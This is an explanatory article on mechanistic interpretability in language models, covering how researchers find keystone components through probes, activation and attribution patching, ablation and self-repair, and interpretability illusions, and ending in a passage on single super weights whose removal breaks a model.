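# Keystone components in language models: how they are found, what happens when they are edited, and what else changes

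## What is inside a language model, and what it means to test a part of it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training sets the network's internal numbers, of which current models have billions, but nobody records what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying the network's internal parts. In its basic experiment, researchers change one component, meaning any internal part they can change on its own, then run the model again and compare the output with the original.

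A few components matter far more than their size suggests. A keystone component is one component, or a small set of them, that alters many seemingly unrelated behaviours when changed. The term broadens "keystone neurons", which *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses for certain small sets of neurons.

### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A typical one is Llama 3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has published. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, which holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer adds its output to this running vector.

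Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both blocks only add to the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll these equations to show that the residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of every block's output so far (leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector). This makes it practical to test individual parts, because a researcher can delete one term from the sum and let the rest of the model run, though every later block then computes on an altered vector.

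Attention moves information between positions. Each block contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors of those positions, and an output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that queries and keys determine where a head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies. In the example, a head at "is" might give most of its weight to "France" and copy information about the country to the end of the prompt.

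The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. In Llama and many other recent models it has three matrices. The up-projection and the gate-projection each turn the 4,096 numbers into 14,336, and the down-projection turns the combined result back into 4,096:

MLP(h) = down( SiLU(gate(h)) ⊙ up(h) )

Here ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that is near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The gate therefore scales each up-projected number. The MLP adds to the residual stream only through the down-projection.

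After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token (ideally " Paris"), appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

### Weights, neurons, directions and features

A weight is a single entry in one of these matrices, and it stays the same for every input once training ends. An activation is a number that the model computes from a particular input. A weight edit is therefore a lasting change that affects every later prompt, while steering (adding, amplifying or suppressing something in the activations as the model runs) lasts only while the researcher applies it.

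A "neuron" is one channel of a layer's computation, but papers differ on which channels count. Zhang and colleagues use the common definition, in which a neuron is one of the MLP's intermediate channels together with the weights that activate it and the weights that carry its output back to the residual stream. By that definition, Llama 3.1-8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of every projection matrix, including those in attention, which gives 1,245,184 neurons for the same model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report that five neurons make up 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of the total in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with the same dimensions, which implies about 226 million neurons. Because the totals differ so much, percentages of neurons can't be compared directly across papers.

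A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and its dot product with the model's current activation measures how strongly it is present. Directions need not line up with neurons. Inside the MLP, each channel passes through the nonlinear function separately, which is some reason to treat individual channels as units. In the residual stream, no operation singles out one coordinate, so a meaningful direction can point anywhere. One drawback of using neurons as units is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

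A feature is a direction that tends to be active for one recognisable concept, such as French text or an unclosed bracket. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour linked to that concept. They caution that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

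Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate, small network that takes an activation vector x, converts it into a much longer list of numbers a, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and the λ term pushes most entries of a to zero. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as x, according to Zhang and colleagues. What comes out is a dictionary of directions and, for any given token, a short list of which ones are active and how strongly.

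A transcoder is similar in design to an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the vector that leaves an MLP from the vector that enters it. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, while an autoencoder's features describe a state. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a version in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They built dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When they replaced all the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. This is a modest figure, even though the prompts were harder than average because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. They also note that the substitute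 may reach the same answer by a different mechanism, so they check their features on the original model by pushing its activations along a feature's direction and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

### Reading, use and dependence

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to track politeness in emails. To check whether politeness can be read from the direction, she can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To support the stronger claim that the model uses the direction when it writes a polite email, she has to intervene. She can use ablation, which removes the direction's contribution, or activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded from another run. Even if the emails turn curt, she still does not know what else depends on the direction. The intervention might also have changed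 the model's arithmetic, French spelling or refusal of dangerous requests.

Each of these claims can be true without the next being true. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. A strongly active component may have no effect because a later layer can cancel it, as Zhang and colleagues note. Barez and colleagues warn that confirming by experiment that a mechanism produces a behaviour does not guarantee control of that behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when one is missing.

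Negative results can also mislead, because testing components one at a time can miss those that matter together. Qin and colleagues identified four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masked them in every combination, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The intact model scored 17.9. Masking any one of the four raised this to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.59 million.

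Researchers choose a behaviour before they test whether a property is readable or whether the model uses a component for it, and the experiment either confirms their guess or fails to. Only the search for other dependencies is a stress test, which damages a component and then measures many behaviours, including ones that nobody expected to change. It cannot detect changes in behaviours left out of the test set.

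Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, ran such a test on five models of about a billion parameters each. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at one layer, let the model write, and had another language model score the text for 21 symptoms taken from the assessment of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Symptoms were about as common after MLP lesions (59.4% of responses) as after attention lesions (56.8%), but the kinds of symptoms differed in a way that a single overall score would have hidden. MLP lesions shifted the text towards vague, formulaic or off-topic writing, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word form. Model size also mattered, since removing one matrix from a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms.

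The method comes from neuropsychology, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is injured. Models are far better subjects in one respect, because a researcher can remove exactly one matrix, rerun the same prompt and put the matrix back, while a brain injury is accidental and doctors cannot undo it. But in both cases, the damaged system may not show what the missing part normally does. Zeroing a matrix puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so Roll and colleagues treat their results as a "controlled stress test" and not as evidence of the matrix's normal function. They also scored texts from the model and from human patients on the same scale, and the patterns of symptoms were largely different.

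*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests this kind of inference on a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked which video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any of 1,560 stopped every game. Some transistors stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of these is, for example, a Donkey Kong transistor, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happens to need and another does not. Anyone who announces a "rhyme neuron" or a "politeness direction" on the strength of an ablation risks the same mistake, because an ablation can show that a behavior depends on a component without showing that the component's function is to produce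 that behavior.

### Breaking a model and bending it

Small parts of a language model can have a large effect in two ways. Losing some parts leaves the model unable to write usable text, so it fails every test. Editing other parts changes the behaviour the researcher meant to change, called the target behaviour, but also shifts another behaviour, while the model still writes fluently. This second change is an off-target effect. Aphasia is a loose parallel. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes Broca's aphasia as making speech effortful and ungrammatical, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with disrupted meaning. A listener who judged by fluency alone would miss Wernicke's aphasia.

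The standard instrument for detecting breakage is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln P(token | all tokens before it) )

which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Lower is better. Say a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing evenly among four tokens at each step. Now a researcher ablates a component and the probabilities fall to 1/20, 1/40 and 1/80. The perplexity is 40. Because damage can span many orders of magnitude, Qin and colleagues report it as

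log₁₀(perplexity after / perplexity before)

which here is log₁₀(40/4) = 1. Each further point means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by another factor of ten on average. They count a set of neurons as critical once masking it pushes the score to 1 or more, and many of their results go far beyond that. Masking five neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to 1.48 million, a score of 5.13. Blind guessing among 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 128,000, so the damaged model was putting its confidence in wrong tokens.

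Perplexity can still rise only slightly when a model is severely damaged. Ji and colleagues masked 126 neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and its perplexity on web text rose from 15.74 to 19.53, a log ratio of 0.09. The same model then scored zero on all four of their benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual problems. Masking 126 random neurons instead raised perplexity to 17.15 and barely changed the general-knowledge score, which went from 0.821 to 0.824. Guessing on that test would earn about 25%, because each question has four options, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could recognise. Perplexity and benchmark scores probably differ so much because a perplexity test supplies the real text before every token, whereas on a benchmark the model has to continue from its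 own output, so its mistakes accumulate.

Perplexity is an even weaker measure of off-target effects. An edit that made a model's medical advice reckless might leave its predictions of Wikipedia text almost unchanged. Researchers can detect such a shift only by measuring the other behaviour directly, so they have to think of testing it first.

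## How candidate components are found: probes, patching and gradients

The candidates for a keystone component in Llama 3.1-8B include 458,752 MLP neurons, by the common definition of a neuron, and an unlimited number of directions. Researchers therefore rank the candidates first with a score that takes little compute, then run careful experiments on those at the top. The score can come from a probe, from patching, or from a gradient, which predicts the effect of patching. All three methods can rank the wrong components first, and some of their errors are systematic, so adding more prompts does not remove them.

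### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe takes the activation vector h at one token position and one layer and computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per label. Each row is a direction, and a label's score is the dot product of h with its row, plus a constant from b. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe to name a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They used about 40,000 sentences in which every word was labeled with one of 45 grammatical tags. Gradient descent adjusted A and b to raise the probability of the correct tag, but left ELMo unchanged. It took smaller steps whenever a pass through the data brought no improvement on a separate set of sentences, and training ended after four such passes in a row. The probe then tagged 97.2% of the words in that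 separate set correctly.

This does not show that ELMo represents parts of speech. The activation at "dog" identifies the word, so the probe might have memorised that "dog" is usually a noun. To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. The tags contain no grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. The linear probe still got 71.2% right. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between this score and the part-of-speech score, here 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity.

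A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. It was as accurate as the linear probe, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

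Control tasks assume that activations cannot contain the answers to a random labelling. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That score made the probe look unselective, but other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. If an activation identifies the word, it already contains the information needed to label word by word.

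Researchers still use these controls, but they now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

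### Removing what a probe can read

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is available in the activations. (The same goes for probes that predict a rhyme the model has yet to write.) Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it. They worked with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and began by training a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations. They then removed the directions that the classifier relied on:

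h′ = h − WᵀWh

where the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. A new classifier might still find the property elsewhere in the vector, so they trained another one, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they passed the reduced vectors to the layer that predicts words and measured how often it was still right.

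Removing hundreds of dimensions could harm a model whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Dimensions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
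|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can detect both part of speech and the start of a phrase, but only removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six is a very small sample.

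Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations as important, but removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, both deletions left accuracy at the same 4.67%. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the set-up. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, because the experiment altered only the final activations. The method also erases only information that a linear classifier can find.

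### Activation patching

Activation patching requires only a behaviour and two prompts that differ in it, whereas probes require a labelled property. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with landmarks. In the clean run, a researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. In the altered run, she uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer should be Rome. In a third run, she uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the component's activation with the stored one, and all later layers compute on the result. If the model now answers Paris, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

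Most patches do not flip the answer, so researchers need a graded metric. A common choice is the difference between the two answers' logits, which are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Say that logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run. Then

recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

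and this one component has restored three quarters of the difference.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The answer to both of these prompts is a place, so a head that detects that a place is needed has much the same activation in both, and swapping that activation changes nothing, even though the head may be indispensable. The direction of the swap matters too. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether that component alone can restore the answer, while copying an altered activation into the clean run, as described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), tests whether the answer depends on the component. If two heads both carry the answer, copying in the clean activation of either might restore it, but altering only one may leave the answer unchanged.

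Patching can also make a component appear responsible for what other components do. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that resolve a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. Patching clean activations into earlier heads, which detect the conflict, removes it. The output then improves, so these heads appear to have resolved the conflict. The paper therefore ranks heads by how much each one adds directly to the answer's logit.

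The main drawback of patching is the time it takes, because every component needs its own patched run. If a forward pass takes 0.05 seconds, patching a million neurons one at a time takes nearly 14 hours for a single pair of prompts and about two months for a hundred pairs. These runs test no combinations of neurons, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs of neurons. Even an exhaustive one-at-a-time search could therefore miss a set like Qin and colleagues' four neurons, which did severe damage only together. The searches for keystone neurons described later rank neurons differently, by adding noise or by comparing scores across tasks.

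### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces those million runs with one calculation. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores every activation. She then does one backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients for training, and obtains the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation at once. For each component, the predicted effect of a patch is

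predicted change = (change in activation) × (gradient of the metric)

or a dot product if the component's activation is a vector. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes for a million neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 in the clean run and 1.0 in the altered run, and the gradient in the clean run is 0.4. Patching the altered value into the clean run should change the metric by (1.0 − 3.0) × 0.4 = −0.8.

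This is exact only if the gradient stays at 0.4 all the way from 3.0 down to 1.0. Often it does not, because effects saturate: beyond some level, more activation barely changes the output. Suppose that the metric depends on the activation a as

M(a) = 8(1 − e^(−a))

which climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Its gradient at 3.0 is about 0.4, as before. But the metric really falls from 7.60 to 5.06, a change of −2.54, more than three times the prediction. Using the gradient from the altered run is no better, because the curve is much steeper at 1.0 and the prediction becomes −5.89.

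Researchers have proposed several repairs. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of the methods that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes along the way:

predicted change = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

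Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Another option is to split the change into several smaller steps and correct each one. These methods give the following results on the curve above.

| Method | Gradient taken at | Predicted change (true value −2.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, clean run | 3.0 | −0.80 |
| Attribution patching, altered run | 1.0 | −5.89 |
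| Averaged gradient, two points | 2.5 and 1.5 | −2.44 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 3.0 | −1.59 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4 | −2.48 |

In real models, Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the activation function's curvature, which is easy to calculate, produced errors above 750%.

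In models of up to 9 billion parameters, the estimates' average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as measured by exact patching, ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects, depending on the model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 19.8% for working out which of two people receives an object and 53.2% for factual recall. A five-step correction reduced the error to 3.5% on the recipient task but only to 48.7% on factual recall. In one small model, a single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%.

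Errors of this size can keep an important component off a shortlist. One attention head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ranked 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Researchers have known for years that some of these estimates are wrong, and in 2026 Zhang and Wang introduced a way to identify the suspect ones without patching every component. They divide the curvature term by the original estimate. A ratio near zero means the estimate is probably sound, and a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The neuron in the example has a ratio of exactly 1. In a 410-million-parameter model, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The method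 is still useful as a first filter, because a false alarm only adds some computation.

Another approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the gradient estimates for later prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that in one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. This is a much larger improvement on facts than the curvature correction achieved, although the two papers measure error differently. On a single new prompt with no earlier data, the error fell by at most 26%. The learned correction is worth the extra computation only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more.

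Estimates from attribution patching may not hold for a new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them with exact patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7 the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching gave its largest positive estimate for instructions with an altered direction, but exact patching showed a negative effect.

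### What to put in a component's place

Ablation raises a similar problem, because "removing" an activation always means replacing it with something. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly chosen text. The earlier neuron had an activation of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.4. If its average activation is 2.5 and we ignore saturation, zero ablation changes the metric by −1.2 and mean ablation by only −0.2. Resample ablation changes it by −0.8 if the other text produces an activation of 1.0, and by +0.4 if it produces 4.0.

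Zero ablation measures the effect of a neuron's entire output, including the part that is the same on every text. Mean ablation measures only the effect of the difference between the neuron's output on the current text and its average output. A component with a large and nearly constant output can therefore look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. This is a serious ambiguity in a search for keystone components, because later layers may depend on a constant that carries no information about the text.

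Zero ablation also puts the model furthest from its normal state. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, and checked the tokens on which that head helped most. The residual stream shrank on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation, so the division scaled up everything that remained. Zero-ablating a head that had been raising the correct token's score sometimes raised that score further. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the scaling fixed during the experiment.

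Resampling keeps activations realistic but adds noise, because the result depends on which text supplies the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) averages over 15 alternative prompts and still reports large differences between them.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when that output goes straight to the final matrix. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets all later layers run on the altered residual stream. In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's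 direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

The reason is that other layers changed their output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The late MLPs also compensated. They lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped raising it. At the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that had contributed 1.0 might show a loss of only 0.3.

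This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout, an earlier explanation, could not have taught it to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would make robustness useful, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

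self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of this needs no other component to respond at all. If S is the size by which the model divides the residual stream before ablation and S′ the size afterwards, then with no other changes

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

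Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the ablation shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. A 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

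Much of the rest comes from a few neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. Say a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving 0.3x. Ablating the head leaves the neuron nothing to cancel, so the logit drops by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In another model, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

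Self-repair varies too much for researchers to correct for it by multiplying every ablation score by a fixed factor. On some tokens it was negligible, and on others the ablated model did better than the intact one. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is spread very unevenly across components, so the most important ones usually still stand out after losing part of their score. Components near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified. In a search for keystone components, a large ablation effect, which remains after any compensation, is therefore more informative than a small one. A small effect may mean that the component does little or that others compensate for it.

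### Patching a direction can open an unused path

Self-repair makes components look less important than they are. Patching a single direction can produce the opposite error. To patch direction v, a unit vector, from prompt A into prompt B, the researcher changes only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand to show what can go wrong. The network turns an input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, so the output always equals x. Only the third activation carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

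Suppose prompt A is x = 5 and prompt B is x = 1, so the hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching the first activation from A into B gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second also changes nothing, because it is zero for both prompts. But patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two, does change the output. The activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch used a difference in the first activation, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which does affect the output but which the network never uses.

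Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", the model answers "Mary", relying partly on the order in which the two names first appear. They patched between sentences that differed only in this order, aiming to make the model answer "John". They found each direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They did this in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. To check for an illusion, they also removed the part of each direction that the following computation ignores, and patched again.

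| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name, and a negative value means the patch strengthened its preference for the right one. Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping the entire MLP had almost none. Removing the ignored part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect, as in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream passed this check, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as one the model really uses. MLPs are especially vulnerable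 to the illusion because their down-projection reduces the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations from real inputs will normally vary partly along directions that the next matrix ignores, so good directions will have an ignored part too. As an example, they apply the check to the toy network's third activation, which carries the information. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the check wrongly rejects the correct direction.

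That calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length, but patching along a direction requires a unit vector. Once (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to length 1, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third activation passes the check. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both tests patch it. The toy network therefore illustrates how the illusion can arise but can't be used to test whether the check detects it.

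Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The learned direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of the answers, while they often reach about 85% in their own work, so they think the search failed to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together flip the answer. This is a fair defence of their metric. But swapping the whole MLP had almost no effect, and this result matters most for finding components because it does not depend on either side's definitions. The learned direction may reveal something about what the MLP could do, but it is poor evidence that the MLP helps to choose the name in a normal run.

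Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the whole activation had an effect of −8% and patching the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%, so the remainder should have an effect of about −55%. By the same rule, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept overshoots, since its effect of 140.7% exceeds the full residual stream's 123.6%.

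Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation, and researchers had taken this to mean that it isolates concepts more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained the search to match the effect of swapping the entire input instead, the excess just before the output largely disappeared in all fourteen models they tested. Inside the network, the usual objective produced effects even at sites where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-activation effect next to every learned one. Measuring that effect needs no training, but at a single token position it can be too low, because the output still depends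 on the unpatched positions. In one of their examples, two words of a film review carried its sentiment, and patching either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

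## Single weights whose removal destroys a model's output

A keystone component can be a single weight. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has nearly 7 billion weights, and setting one particular weight to zero leaves it unable to write a sentence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found this weight and similar ones in other models, and named them super weights. *BERT Busters* (2021) had already reported that disabling fewer than 0.001% of BERT's weights badly degrades its predictions, while disabling as many others at random has almost no effect. In Llama-7B, 0.001% of the weights would be about 70,000.

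### Finding the weight in one forward pass

Yu and colleagues look for super weights in the down-projection, the matrix that carries an MLP's result back to the residual stream. For token i, the number it adds to coordinate j of the residual stream is

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

where X_ik is the activation of the MLP's intermediate channel k, and W_jk is the weight joining that channel to coordinate j. In Llama-7B the sum has 11,008 terms. Suppose typical activations are about 0.5 and typical weights about 0.02, with random signs. The terms mostly cancel, and the sum is around 1 in size. If one channel instead has an activation of 400 and a weight of 2, that term alone is 800 and the others hardly matter.

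The search needs only one short prompt. At each layer, the researcher records the largest value entering the down-projection and the largest value leaving it. In Llama-7B, both values spike at layer 2. The input spike is in channel 7003 and the output spike is in channel 3968, so the candidate is the weight that connects those channels, one of about 45 million in that matrix. The researcher sets it to zero and repeats the search until the spikes are mostly gone.

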